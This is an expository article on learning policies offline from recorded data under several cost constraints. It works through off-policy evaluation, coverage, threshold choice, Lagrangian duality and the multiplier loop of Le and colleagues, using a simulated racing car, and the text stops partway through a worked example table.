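# Learning policies from recorded data under several constraints, and certifying them with off-policy evaluation

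## The problem: a better policy from old data, within set limits

Batch policy learning under constraints is the machine learning problem of computing a better decision rule, called a policy, from a fixed record of a system's past behavior. The policy must keep each of several costs that build up over time under a set limit. The learning is called "batch" or "offline" because the learner gets no new trials.

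*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) is the founding work, and its main test case is a simulated racing car. The record held about 94,000 steps of driving, taken from randomised runs of a fast but far from smooth controller that had learned by trial and error without limits. The task was to learn from this record a policy that still covered the track quickly but braked less and kept closer to the centre of the lane. These goals conflict because a fast driver cuts corners and brakes often to make the turns. Le and colleagues set the limits on braking and distance from the centre at about three quarters of the original controller's totals, so the original controller exceeded both.

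In a simulator, the car could practise more. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples where this is not an option, because real people are part of the environment, nobody has an accurate simulator of them, and a learner's early mistakes would affect patients or students. But such systems do log their normal operation, and batch learning must rely on those logs.

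### States, policies and discounted costs

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in a state x, the decision-maker takes an action a and incurs a cost c(x, a), and the system moves to a next state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. For a car, the state might consist of its speed, its position in the lane and the shape of the road ahead. A single camera image is not enough because it doesn't show speed, so Le and colleagues stacked three frames from successive moments.

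A policy π maps each state to an action, for instance "when entering a left-hand bend at this speed, steer left and release the accelerator". The behaviour policy is the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the recorded data. The target policy is the one whose costs we want to know.

Costs arrive at every step, and the model adds them up with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Over the randomness of the starting state and of everything that follows, the expected main cost is

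C(π) = E[ c(x₀, a₀) + γ c(x₁, a₁) + γ² c(x₂, a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.95, braking now adds 1 to the sum, and braking fourteen steps from now adds about 0.5. If a car brakes at every step forever, the sum is still finite, at 1/(1 − γ) = 20. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon, and it roughly measures how many future steps contribute substantially to the sum. Many papers maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which changes only the sign.

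### Value functions and the two Bellman operators

Learning and evaluation both use two functions. The value function C^π(x) is the expected discounted cost of following π from state x, such as the entry of the hairpin. The Q function Q^π(x, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state x, whatever π would do there, and following π afterwards. At the hairpin, a could be staying on the gas for one more step. Averaging Q^π(x, π(x)) over the starting states gives C(π).

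The cost from here on equals the cost of this step plus γ times the cost from the next state on. The Bellman evaluation operator applies this identity to any guess Q and returns a better one:

(T^π Q)(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ E[ Q(x′, π(x′)) ]

For the car, the new figure for one more step on the gas is the cost of that step plus the discounted old figure for what this particular driver does next. The Bellman optimality operator changes one term:

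(T Q)(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ E[ min over a′ of Q(x′, a′) ]

Here the step on the gas precedes whichever next action looks cheapest under the current guess, and no particular driver comes into it.

Each operator leaves exactly one function unchanged: Q^π for the evaluation operator, and the Q function of the best policy for the optimality operator. Applying an operator repeatedly converges to that function from any starting guess, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For the car that always brakes, with γ = 0.9 and a first guess of zero, the successive guesses for its braking cost are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and they climb towards 10. The gap after k rounds is 10 × 0.9^k, which falls below 0.1 at round 44.

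Both operators contain an expectation over the next state, and computing it requires the probabilities p. In the batch setting p is unknown, so batch methods estimate the expectation by fitting a regression to the sampled next states in the record. Fitted Q iteration does this with the optimality operator to learn a policy, and fitted Q evaluation does it with the evaluation operator to estimate the cost of a given policy.

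### The formal statement

The record D is a list of n tuples (x, a, x′, c, g), one for each recorded step: state, action, next state, main cost, and a vector g of m constraint costs. In the racing case m = 2. The first constraint cost is 1 if the action includes braking and 0 otherwise, and the second is the distance from the centre of the lane. Discounting and summing each of them just as for the main cost gives a vector G(π) of m expected totals. With a vector τ of m thresholds, the problem is

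minimise C(π) over policies π in a class Π, subject to G(π) ≤ τ,

where the inequality has to hold for every component separately.

Le and colleagues assume that the problem is feasible, meaning that at least one policy in the class meets all the limits. If τ is set to require a fast lap with no braking at all, no amount of data will produce one. They do not assume that the recorded policies met any of the limits, so copying the recorded driving, or even choosing the best recorded driver, may not solve the problem. Bad driving is still useful data, because a step on which the driver ran wide shows where the car goes when steered that way.

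### Why a limit is hard to check offline

Constraints are common in ordinary supervised learning. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to approve or refuse loans and requires that it approve no more than 30 per cent of applicants. The bank can check this by running the classifier on the applications on file and counting the approvals. Jiang and Xie state a bound for a classifier's error rate that holds for any yes-or-no count. With n independent examples, the counted rate is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 applications and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.4 percentage points. The check works because the classifier does not influence who applies.

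A driver influences which situations come up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old driver entered 10 per cent of the recorded bends fast. The new policy brakes in 5 per cent of slow bends and 60 per cent of fast ones, and the limit is braking in 20 per cent of all bends. Running the new policy over the recorded bends, as one would a classifier, gives a braking rate of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 10.5 per cent, which is well within the limit. But the new policy also accelerates harder on the straights, so on the road it enters half of all bends fast. Its true rate is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 32.5 per cent, about three times the estimate. A bigger record would not have helped, because the estimate would still converge to the rate for the old driver's mix of slow and fast bends.

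The general form of this uses the discounted occupancy d^π(x, a), the share of its discounted time that policy π spends in state x taking action a. In those terms each constraint cost is a weighted average,

Gᵢ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d^π(x, a) gᵢ(x, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. The per-step costs gᵢ are in the record. The weights d^π are not, since the record was made with the weights of the behaviour policy. Working out Gᵢ(π) all the same is the problem of off-policy evaluation, and Le and colleagues identify it as the crucial technical difference between their setting and constrained supervised learning. The main cost needs the same kind of estimate, but the stakes differ: an error there means a slower lap than promised, whereas an error in a constraint cost can mean that a driver who breaks the limit goes out on the road as one who keeps it.

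### Distribution shift and coverage

The gap between the two sets of weights is called distribution shift. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) defines it as the mismatch between the state-action distributions of the dataset and the target policy, and treats it as a major obstacle to learning from few samples. Some shift is unavoidable if the recorded policies broke the limits, because any acceptable policy then has to behave differently from them.

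The harm from this shift depends on coverage, meaning how well the record includes the states and actions that the target policy would reach. One common measure is the largest ratio of the target policy's occupancy to the recorded one. In the example above, fast bends make up half of the new driver's bends and a tenth of the recorded ones, so the ratio is 5. With 1,000 recorded bends, half of the estimate would depend on 100 of them, which is not ideal but workable. If the old driver had never entered a bend fast, the ratio would be infinite and the record would contain no data on half of the new driver's bends. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent policy improvement is impossible with an infinite ratio without further assumptions.

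Coverage is different from the amount of data. Another million laps by the same cautious driver would add no coverage of the fast bends. Coverage also concerns actions as much as states. If the old driver braked at the hairpin on every lap, the record covers the hairpin thoroughly but has no data on coasting through it. Coverage also depends on the policy in question, so the same record can be ample for a slightly smoother driver and useless for a racing line. Steier contrasts offline learning with online learning, where the learner builds its own coverage by exploring. An offline learner is limited to the coverage the behaviour policy left.

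Generalisation can reduce how much the record must cover. Jiang and Xie show that if a model describes states by a few features and costs are linear in them, the record only needs to cover the directions in feature space that the target policy uses. This is possible even where the raw ratio is infinite. The guarantee then depends on the features being the right ones. A model that extrapolates braking distances from slow bends to fast ones may be right, but the record has no data from fast bends to check it against.

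### Where the formulation comes from

A Markov decision process with limits on additional costs is a constrained Markov decision process, and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's book of 1999. Routledge, its publisher, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as minimising delays and the probability of loss while maximising throughput. If the state space is finite and the probabilities p are known, the occupancy weights turn the whole problem into a linear program. The unknowns are the numbers d(x, a) ≥ 0, and the program is

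minimise Σ d(x, a) c(x, a)

subject to Σ d(x, a) gᵢ(x, a) ≤ (1 − γ) τᵢ for each limit i,

and Σₐ d(x′, a) = (1 − γ) χ(x′) + γ Σ p(x′ | x, a) d(x, a) for each state x′,

where χ is the distribution of starting states. The last line is bookkeeping: the time spent in a state has to match the rate at which the system starts there or arrives from elsewhere. One reads off the policy by taking each action in state x in proportion to d(x, a), and the best policy may turn out to be a random one. There is no estimation problem anywhere in this, because p is given. But the program needs one bookkeeping equation per state, and a single frame of the racing game is an image of 96 by 96 pixels in three colours, or 27,648 numbers. Nobody can list those states, let alone write down p.

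*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) does not assume a known model. The learner gathers experience as it goes and changes its policy a little at a time, with a guarantee that the policy nearly satisfies the limits at every update. Checking whether a proposed policy is within its limits would still require off-policy evaluation, so the method replaces the objective and the constraints with approximations computed from samples of the current policy. These approximations hold as long as the next policy stays close to the current one. The method therefore needs fresh driving after every update, and much of that driving is done by half-trained policies.

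The 2019 formulation uses no new driving data. Le and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied constrained policy learning in the batch setting before. The problem statement has changed little since. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) still poses it as a constrained Markov decision process over a static dataset with one budget per constraint, though it sums over a fixed number of steps without discounting. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) starts from a dataset of safe and unsafe trajectories generated by an unknown behaviour policy. The standard form it sets out has a single expected-cost limit and, in response to distribution shift, a cap on how far the new policy may depart from the old one. The case with several limits at once is still less developed. Ni and colleagues observe that existing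 methods built on the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that generates actions to match a desired return, were designed for only one constraint.

In practice, someone first has to turn "drive smoothly" into a number per step and choose the threshold τ. Any fault in those choices affects every later step. The learning algorithm then searches for a policy with a low main cost that appears to keep within the limits. The next step is to estimate that policy's constraint costs from the recorded data, and then to bound the error in those estimates, given the data's size and coverage. Only then can anyone decide whether to deploy the policy. If the estimate is 9.5 against a threshold of 10 and the error could be as large as 1, the true cost may be 10.5, so the policy should not be deployed.

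## Writing the requirements as costs and thresholds

A requirement such as "drive smoothly" must enter the problem as a function g(x, a) that assigns a number to every step. Le and colleagues require this number to be bounded and never negative, with higher numbers for worse steps. In the racing case, their smoothness cost is the braking indicator, which they offer only as an approximation. It counts a light touch on the brake the same as an emergency stop and ignores even a violent swerve, so a policy could swerve a lot and still stay within the limit.

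The lane cost is instead proportional to the distance from the centre, so one step at 4 metres adds as much cost as four steps at 1 metre. A designer who thinks the single step is worse can square the distance, so that it adds 16 and the four steps add 4 in total. All the limits are upper limits, so the designer has to restate any minimum as a maximum. For example, "Accelerate on at least 30 per cent of steps" becomes a cost of 1 for each step without acceleration, with a limit of 70 per cent of steps.

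A forbidden state can also be written as an indicator cost. In Le and colleagues' simpler test case, an agent crosses a frozen lake, represented as a grid with holes, and the constraint cost is 1 when it steps into a hole. A fall ends the episode, so the episode's total is 1 if the agent fell and 0 otherwise, and the expected total is the probability of falling. They set the threshold at 0.1 and read it as an acceptable probability of failure. That reading is exact only without discounting. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 50 adds only 0.61 to the total, so the expected total understates the probability.

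If the episode goes on after a violation, as when a car leaves the road and comes back, the total can exceed 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the relation that still holds without discounting:

P(ever in an unsafe state) ≤ E[number of steps in unsafe states]

A limit of 0.01 on the expected count therefore guarantees that at most one lap in a hundred leaves the road. But a car can meet that standard and still exceed the limit. If it leaves the road on one lap in a hundred and stays off for 50 steps each time, its expected count is 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a suitable cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of a violation, but the two are not equivalent.

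### New costs for old records

An analyst can define these costs after the data has been recorded, because the way the car moves from x to x′ under action a does not depend on them. To add a cost, the analyst writes a new function g and computes its value for each recorded tuple. Le and colleagues contrast this with conventional online learning, where the agent has to relearn from scratch when the cost function changes.

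The function can be computed only if the log contains its inputs. The braking indicator needs only the action, while the lane distance needs a position or an image from which a program can measure it. A limit on cabin noise needs sound recorded during the drive. A limit on jerky steering needs the previous step's action, which the tuple (x, a, x′) lacks, so the analyst has to recover it from the order of the record and add it to the state. Even if a new constraint's costs are easy to compute, the constraint may favour driving that the old data cover poorly.

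Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, use a language model to write g when the records contain few or no violations. They give it a description of the task and a safety rule in plain words, and ask for a cost function somewhat stricter than the rule. If they have examples of unsafe steps (at most 100), the function must flag all of them. The share of safe data it flags must also fall within a preset range. If the function fails, they return the results to the language model for another attempt. After a maximum number of attempts, they take the best candidate, which may still miss some unsafe steps. They then use the adopted function to relabel the old data.

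### What a threshold of 10 means

Suppose a car brakes on 10 per cent of its steps, spread evenly, and γ = 0.99. Its constraint cost is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. In general, limiting an event to a share s of steps corresponds to a threshold τ = s/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the same car would have a constraint cost of 2, so a threshold can't be interpreted without its discount factor.

The conversion assumes that braking is spread evenly, but the sum does not enforce this. A car that brakes on each of its first ten steps and never again has a constraint cost of 9.6. A car that does not brake for 230 steps and then brakes at every step forever has a cost of 9.9. Both meet a limit of 10. The first result is reasonable, but hardly anyone who asked for braking on at most a tenth of steps would accept the second. A discount factor closer to 1 delays the problem but does not remove it.

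Some recent work, such as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the conversion by summing costs over a fixed-length episode without discounting. A threshold of 100 then means an average of 100 braking steps per episode, which is much easier to explain to whoever has to approve it.

### Choosing the threshold

The easiest reference point for a threshold is a policy that already exists. On the frozen lake, Le and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 was roughly 75 per cent of the behaviour policy's own constraint cost, which puts that cost at about 0.13. Averaging the recorded episodes gives the behaviour policy's cost directly, without off-policy evaluation. A threshold set this way is on a realistic scale, but it only requires the new policy to improve on the old one. If the old driver left the road on 13 per cent of laps, a new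 driver who did so on 10 per cent would be better but still unacceptable for a real car.

How hard a threshold is to meet depends on how it compares with the cost of the policy that collected the data. *COptiDICE* (2022) tested several offline algorithms on small, randomly generated decision problems, with thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12 and a data-collection policy whose cost was 0.09 or 0.11. The method it introduced stayed within the thresholds across this range, while the others exceeded them, especially the lowest ones.

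A threshold can also be so low that the main task suffers. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) warns that an arbitrarily small threshold can produce policies that fail the task, and *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that thresholds often take much tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a uniform threshold of 20 on a set of simulated robot tasks drove every method's returns to near zero on two of them. The paper proposes scaling the threshold to each task's difficulty. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, since a test that every method fails can't distinguish them. It is wrong for a deployed system, where a limit on collisions shouldn't loosen when the task gets harder. There the threshold has to come from a regulator or whoever bears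 the harm, and it may differ between sites. Bai and colleagues point out that most offline methods train for a single threshold fixed in advance, so changing it requires a new training run, though no new data.

Sometimes no policy meets all the limits, even though each is achievable alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two drivers are available. One brakes little but cuts corners, with a braking cost of 5 and a lane cost of 30. The other has a braking cost of 15 and a lane cost of 10. If the limits are 8 for braking and 15 for lane, each driver meets one and breaks the other. Alternating between them doesn't help either, because the braking limit requires the corner-cutter on at least 70 per cent of laps and the lane limit allows at most 25 per cent. Someone has to raise the braking limit to 12.5, or the lane limit to 24, or both by smaller amounts. The data can show how each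 choice would affect braking and lane costs, but not which requirement matters less.

Le and colleagues assume Slater's condition, which is slightly stronger than feasibility because it requires a policy that is strictly below every threshold, G(π) < τ. The condition fails when a threshold equals the lowest achievable value. They suggest increasing τ by a tiny amount, which works for that borderline case but doesn't help with the two drivers above. A requirement of zero collisions is always such a borderline case, because a cost that is never negative can't be strictly below 0.

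### The average, the episode and the single step

The threshold in Le and colleagues' formulation applies to an expected sum, so it limits an average over episodes. Two stricter-sounding alternatives put the limit on each episode's total, or on the cost at each step:

E[ Σ γᵗ g(xₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ τ  (expected sum)

P( Σ γᵗ g(xₜ, aₜ) ≤ τ ) = 1  (every episode)

P( g(xₜ, aₜ) ≤ τ ) = 1 for every t  (every step, or "state-wise")

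The same driving can meet a limit on the total cost but break a limit on the cost of a single step, or the reverse. For example, a lap might have 100 steps, with each step's cost being the distance from the lane centre in metres and no discounting. The limit on the total is 100 and the limit on a single step is 4, where the road ends.

| Driver | Expected total at most 100 | Every lap's total at most 100 | Every step at most 4 m |
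|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic: 0.5 m off centre on 19 laps in 20, 3 m off on the other | Met (62.5) | Broken (300 on one lap in 20) | Met |
| Corner-cutter: 0.5 m off, except for one step per lap at 5 m | Met (54.5) | Met (54.5) | Broken |
| Steady but off-line: 2 m off at every step | Broken (200) | Broken (200) | Met |

A limit on every lap implies the same limit on the average, but not the reverse, as the erratic driver shows. Neither implies the limit on single steps or follows from it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls limits on the expected sum "soft" because they permit very costly steps if these are rare enough. They still limit how often high costs occur. By Markov's inequality, a cost that is never negative can reach k times its average in at most one episode in k, so under an average limit of 100, at most one lap in three can have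 a cost of 300 or more.

The gap matters for Le and colleagues' method because it returns a mixture policy, which picks one of several learned policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. An equal mixture of a driver with a braking cost of 4 and one with a braking cost of 16 averages 10, so it meets a limit of 10 even though the second driver, who is well above the limit, drives half the laps. This may be acceptable for ride comfort or fuel use across a fleet, but the average is little help to a passenger who gets the second driver.

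An episode limit can be rewritten as a limit on every step. Wachi and colleagues track the remaining budget η, which starts at τ and follows the rule

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − gₜ)/γ

An episode stays within its limit exactly when no step's cost exceeds the budget remaining at that step, η. If the state includes η, a driver with three braking steps left can behave differently from one with nine left. Updating η requires only the recorded costs, so an analyst can add it to old data.

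### Hard limits in the work of 2026

Wachi and colleagues' survey found that most offline work up to 2024 limited the expected sum of costs. Several 2026 methods instead aim for state-wise constraints, which they define in nearly the same way. A violation function h(s) is at most 0 in an acceptable state and positive in a forbidden one. Xue and colleagues set the cost to 1 wherever h(s) > 0 and require a total cost of zero. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require an expected total of zero with nonnegative costs. This amounts to the same requirement, because nonnegative totals can average zero only if a positive total has probability zero. A positive threshold would not enforce a state-wise constraint, as *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* observes, because it permits some violations on average.

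Checking the current state is not enough to enforce a hard limit, because a later violation may already be unavoidable. For example, suppose a car on a line of cells moves as many cells per step as its speed and can slow by one unit before each move. At speed 3 with two free cells before a wall, it has not hit anything yet. But even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves two cells on the first step and hits the wall on the second. Xue and colleagues call such states "safe-yet-infeasible", and they are common in records where a human stops the robot just before a collision. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses emergency braking to show how an action can be admissible now but make a later crash unavoidable.

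The definition therefore looks ahead. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, a state is feasible if

V*(s) = min over π of max over t of h(sₜ) ≤ 0,

meaning that some policy keeps even the worst future moment acceptable. Wang and Zhang build the feasible set from the outside in. They begin with all states that have no violation now, and repeatedly remove those from which no action is certain to lead back into the set. The car in front of the wall survives the first removal and goes in the second.

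The numbers that h assigns affect how early V* gives warning of an unavoidable violation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses −1 for a step without cost and 25 for a step with one, and it estimates V* with a discounted recursion. Under that recursion, an unavoidable violation k steps ahead gives the present state a value of −1 + 26γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this value is positive, and so gives warning, up to 324 steps before the violation. With 1 in place of 25, it would give warning only up to 68 steps before.

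Wang and Zhang report that their policies satisfied the average-cost limit on all 17 benchmark tasks. This is good evidence that the policies keep the expected sum of costs within a limit, but weaker evidence that they meet a hard limit at every step.

### Constraints and fixed penalties

A designer could skip thresholds altogether, put a fixed price λ on each constraint cost and minimise C(π) + λᵀG(π) with an ordinary learner. Le and colleagues' Proposition 2.1 relates the two approaches. It has three conditions:

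- The set of policies is convex, which they arrange by allowing mixtures.
- Slater's condition holds.
- The constraint makes a difference, so that dropping it would lower the best achievable main cost.

Then for every penalty weight λ > 0 there is a threshold τ, and for every τ there is a λ, such that the penalised and constrained problems share optimal solutions.

A policy π* that is optimal for a multiplier λ also solves the constrained problem with thresholds τ = G(π*). If another policy met those thresholds with a lower main cost, its penalised total would also be lower, and π* would not have been optimal. Going from thresholds to a multiplier uses duality. The constrained problem can be written as a minimum over policies of a maximum over multipliers of C(π) + λᵀ(G(π) − τ). Under convexity and Slater's condition, the minimum and maximum can be swapped, and the required multiplier λ*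 is the one that attains the outer maximum. The constrained optimum minimises the penalised cost at λ*, with the constant term λ*ᵀτ dropping out. Le and colleagues use this equivalence to recast several older methods as constrained problems, including ones that keep a policy close to an expert's demonstrations.

None of this determines which λ the designer should use. A designer who picks λ learns the corresponding threshold τ only after solving the penalised problem, and finding λ* for a given τ means solving the constrained problem, which was the original task.

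Even the right penalty weight may not lead the learner to the best policy. Suppose a fast driver has a main cost of 100 and a braking cost of 20, a smooth driver has 130 and 5, and the limit on braking is 10. The best policy uses the fast driver on a third of the laps and the smooth driver on the rest, which meets the limit at a main cost of 120. If the weight on braking is below 2, the penalised learner picks the fast driver, who breaks the limit. Above 2, it picks the smooth driver, whose main cost of 130 is higher than necessary. At exactly 2, both drivers and all their mixtures have the same penalised cost of 140, so minimising that cost does not single out the best mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem in which no linear combination of rewards induces the desired policy.

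Experiments show the same jumps. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated ant robot with fixed penalties. A penalty of 1 produced policies with very high constraint costs, and a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. Le and colleagues likewise found that policies from one-shot penalised learning were sensitive to step changes in λ. A grid search over penalties is possible, but trying ten values per constraint takes 100 learning runs for two constraints and 100,000 for five.

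Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a workable penalty by bisection took seven full training runs. A threshold is in the units of the quantity it limits, such as braking steps, whereas a penalty is an exchange rate between that quantity and the main cost, which few people have an intuition for. The right penalty also depends on the scale of the cost function. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports that similar results required a larger penalty weight when the cost of falling into a hole was lowered.

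Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, where no particular level has to hold. They worry about firm requirements, which penalties let someone relax without anyone noticing. If an engineer raises the braking limit from 10 to 20, others can see the change in the specification and dispute it. In the two-driver example, lowering the penalty weight from 2.1 to 1.9 raises the braking cost from 5 to 20, but the change looks like routine tuning.

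## The multiplier loop around an ordinary batch learner

The multiplier loop finds the right penalty weights by adjusting them repeatedly. It learns a policy at the current weights and estimates that policy's constraint costs from the recorded data. It then raises the weight on any limit the policy exceeds, lowers the weight on any limit the policy stays below, and learns again. Each learning run is an ordinary batch problem with a single cost, so Le and colleagues can use any batch learner. The loop returns a mixture of all the policies it learned.

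### From limits to a game

The loop works on the Lagrangian, which adds to the main cost a charge for each limit:

L(π, λ) = C(π) + λᵀ(G(π) − τ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

If a fixed policy π meets every limit, no entry of G(π) − τ is positive, so L is largest at λ = 0, where it equals C(π). If π exceeds a limit, even slightly, raising that limit's multiplier increases L without bound, so the maximum over λ is infinite. Minimising this maximum over policies is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

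This makes the problem a zero-sum game in which a policy player chooses π to minimize L and a multiplier player chooses λ to maximize it. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

In the constrained problem, the policy player moves first and the multiplier player then maximises L over λ. This order is awkward for a learner because the maximum jumps to infinity when a policy exceeds a constraint limit. The reverse order is much easier. With λ fixed, −λᵀτ is a constant, so minimising L over policies is a standard batch problem with cost c + λᵀg at each step, and its solution is the best response to λ. But the reverse order can give a lower value, and then no multiplier leads to the constrained optimum.

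Suppose only two drivers are available and the limit on braking cost is τ = 5. The fast driver has C = 10 and G = 8, and the careful driver has C = 20 and G = 2. Only the careful driver meets the limit, so the constrained optimum is 20. In the reverse order, where λ is chosen before the driver, L is 10 + 3λ for the fast driver and 20 − 3λ for the careful one. The smaller of the two is largest at λ = 5/3, where both equal 15, which is 5 below the constrained optimum.

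### Mixtures close the gap

If mixtures are allowed, using each driver on half the drives gives G = 5 and C = 15. This meets the limit and matches the value of the reverse order. The two orders now give the same value, a property called strong duality.

In general, the two players can swap order because L is linear in both λ and the mixture weights, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. L is linear in the weights because a mixture's expected costs are the weighted averages of its members' costs. Slater's condition ensures that the best multiplier is finite. The individual policies can be as irregular as any neural network, because L does not have to be linear in their parameters. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) applies the same idea to fair classifiers, using randomised classifiers as the mixed strategies that make the swap possible.

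The averaging is exact only if a car draws its policy once, at the start of a drive, and keeps it to the end. If it drew a new policy at every step, it could reach a hairpin at the fast driver's speed and then brake as late as the careful driver does at low speed. Its costs then need not lie between those of the two drivers.

In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each draw a policy independently, about 500 use the fast policy at any one time, with a standard deviation of 16. The fleet's average expected braking cost therefore stays within about 0.1 of 5 most of the time. If an operator instead assigned the fast policy permanently to exactly 500 cars, the average would be the same, but the same owners would always get the hard braking.

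In principle, a single randomized policy can replace the mixture by choosing each action in state x in proportion to the members' combined occupancy d(x, a), as the linear program for a known model does. But computing those occupancies requires the unknown transition probabilities, so drawing one policy at the start of each drive is more practical.

### The loop in outline

The loop comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018). They wanted the most accurate classifier, such as one for loan applicants, subject to limits on how much its decisions may differ between groups. They compute the best response with one call to a standard algorithm that can weight each training mistake differently, and they check the limits by counting the classifier's decisions on the training data. Le and colleagues kept the loop but replaced the classification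 algorithm with a batch policy learner and the counting with off-policy evaluation.

Their general version leaves both the learner and the multiplier update open. In round t it does the following:

1. Find the best response π_t to the current multipliers λ_t.
2. Form the mixture π̂_t, which gives equal weight to π₁, …, π_t, and the average λ̂_t of the multipliers so far.
3. Compute L_max, the largest L that any multipliers could reach against π̂_t.
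4. Compute L_min, the smallest L that any policy could reach against λ̂_t. This takes a second best response.
5. If L_max − L_min is at most a tolerance ω, return π̂_t.
6. Otherwise, let an online learning algorithm choose λ_{t+1} from the results so far.

The difference L_max − L_min is the duality gap. Setting λ to 0 shows that L_max is at least C(π̂_t). L_min is at most C*, the cost of the best mixture within the limits, because the penalty term for that mixture is never positive at any λ. So when the gap is at most ω, the returned mixture's cost is at most C* + ω, and the learner can verify this without the value of C*.

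### One round in full

The main algorithm uses fitted Q iteration (FQI) to find the best response, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) to estimate the costs, and exponentiated gradient to update the multipliers. It also needs a learning rate η and a bound B on the sum of the multipliers.

Exponentiated gradient keeps the sum of its entries fixed at B, but the right multipliers may sum to less. Le and colleagues therefore add a slack coordinate, which holds the unused part B − Σλᵢ and corresponds to an artificial constraint that is always exactly met. All m + 1 coordinates start at B/(m + 1). With B = 9 and two constraints, braking and lane distance, the two multipliers and the slack coordinate each start at 3.

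**Learning the policy.** FQI learns π_t from the combined cost c + λ_tᵀg. It starts from an arbitrary function Q₀, and in pass k it computes a target for each recorded step i:

yᵢ = cᵢ + λ_tᵀgᵢ + γ min over a of Q_{k−1}(x′ᵢ, a)

A regression then fits Q_k(xᵢ, aᵢ) to these targets by least squares. Suppose a recorded step has a main cost of 0.1, uses the brake and is 0.5 metres off centre, with multipliers of 2 on braking and 1 on distance. Its combined cost is 0.1 + 2 + 0.5 = 2.6. If the lowest Q value in the next state is 10 and γ = 0.95, the target is 2.6 + 9.5 = 12.1. After K passes, the policy takes the action with the lowest Q_K in each state. When the multipliers change, new targets can be computed from the same record, so no new driving is needed. But the minimum also covers actions that the old driver never took in x′. Q is an extrapolation for those actions, and the policy tends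 to choose them when their values are wrongly low.

FQE computes the estimates Ĉ(π_t) and Ĝᵢ(π_t) with the same kind of regression, but uses the value of the action π_t would take instead of the minimum over actions. The estimates for the mixture π̂_t are the averages of these estimates over all rounds so far, so the mixture needs no separate evaluation.

**Testing the gap.** A second FQI run learns a policy π̃ from c + λ̂_tᵀg, and FQE estimates its costs. Then

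L̂_max = Ĉ(π̂_t) + B × max(0, largest excess of Ĝ(π̂_t) over τ)

L̂_min = Ĉ(π̃) + λ̂_tᵀ(Ĝ(π̃) − τ)

The first formula is short because the best reply to a mixture puts the whole budget B on the limit that the mixture exceeds most, or on the slack if the mixture meets every limit.

**Updating the multipliers.** If the gap is still above ω, let z_t be the vector Ĝ(π_t) − τ with a 0 appended for the slack. The update multiplies every coordinate by a factor and rescales the result so that it sums to B again:

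λ_{t+1}[i] = B × λ_t[i] e^{ηz_t[i]} / Σⱼ λ_t[j] e^{ηz_t[j]}

When π_t exceeds a limit, that limit's z is positive and its weight grows relative to the slack, whereas the weight shrinks when π_t is below the limit. Le and colleagues print e^{−ηz} in this formula, which reverses both effects. The worked example below shows why that must be an error.

Each round takes two FQI runs and 2(m + 1) FQE evaluations, or six evaluations for the racing car's two constraints. With 50 passes in each of these eight runs, a round trains 400 regressions. Some of this computation is easy to avoid. L̂_min depends only on the value of π̃ under the combined cost, so one evaluation can replace m + 1. A network with several outputs can evaluate all the costs of a policy together. Since the gap test has no effect on the next multipliers, running it every tenth round would remove most of the second FQI runs.

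### A worked example

This example uses the fast and careful drivers again, with τ = 5, B = 4 and η = 0.1, and assumes that learning and evaluation are exact. There is one constraint, so the multiplier and the slack both start at 2. The best response is the careful driver when λ is above 5/3 and the fast driver when it is below.

| Round | λ | Policy learned | Mixture's C | Mixture's G | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
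| 1 | 2.00 | careful | 20.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.70 | careful | 20.00 | 2.00 | 5.55 |
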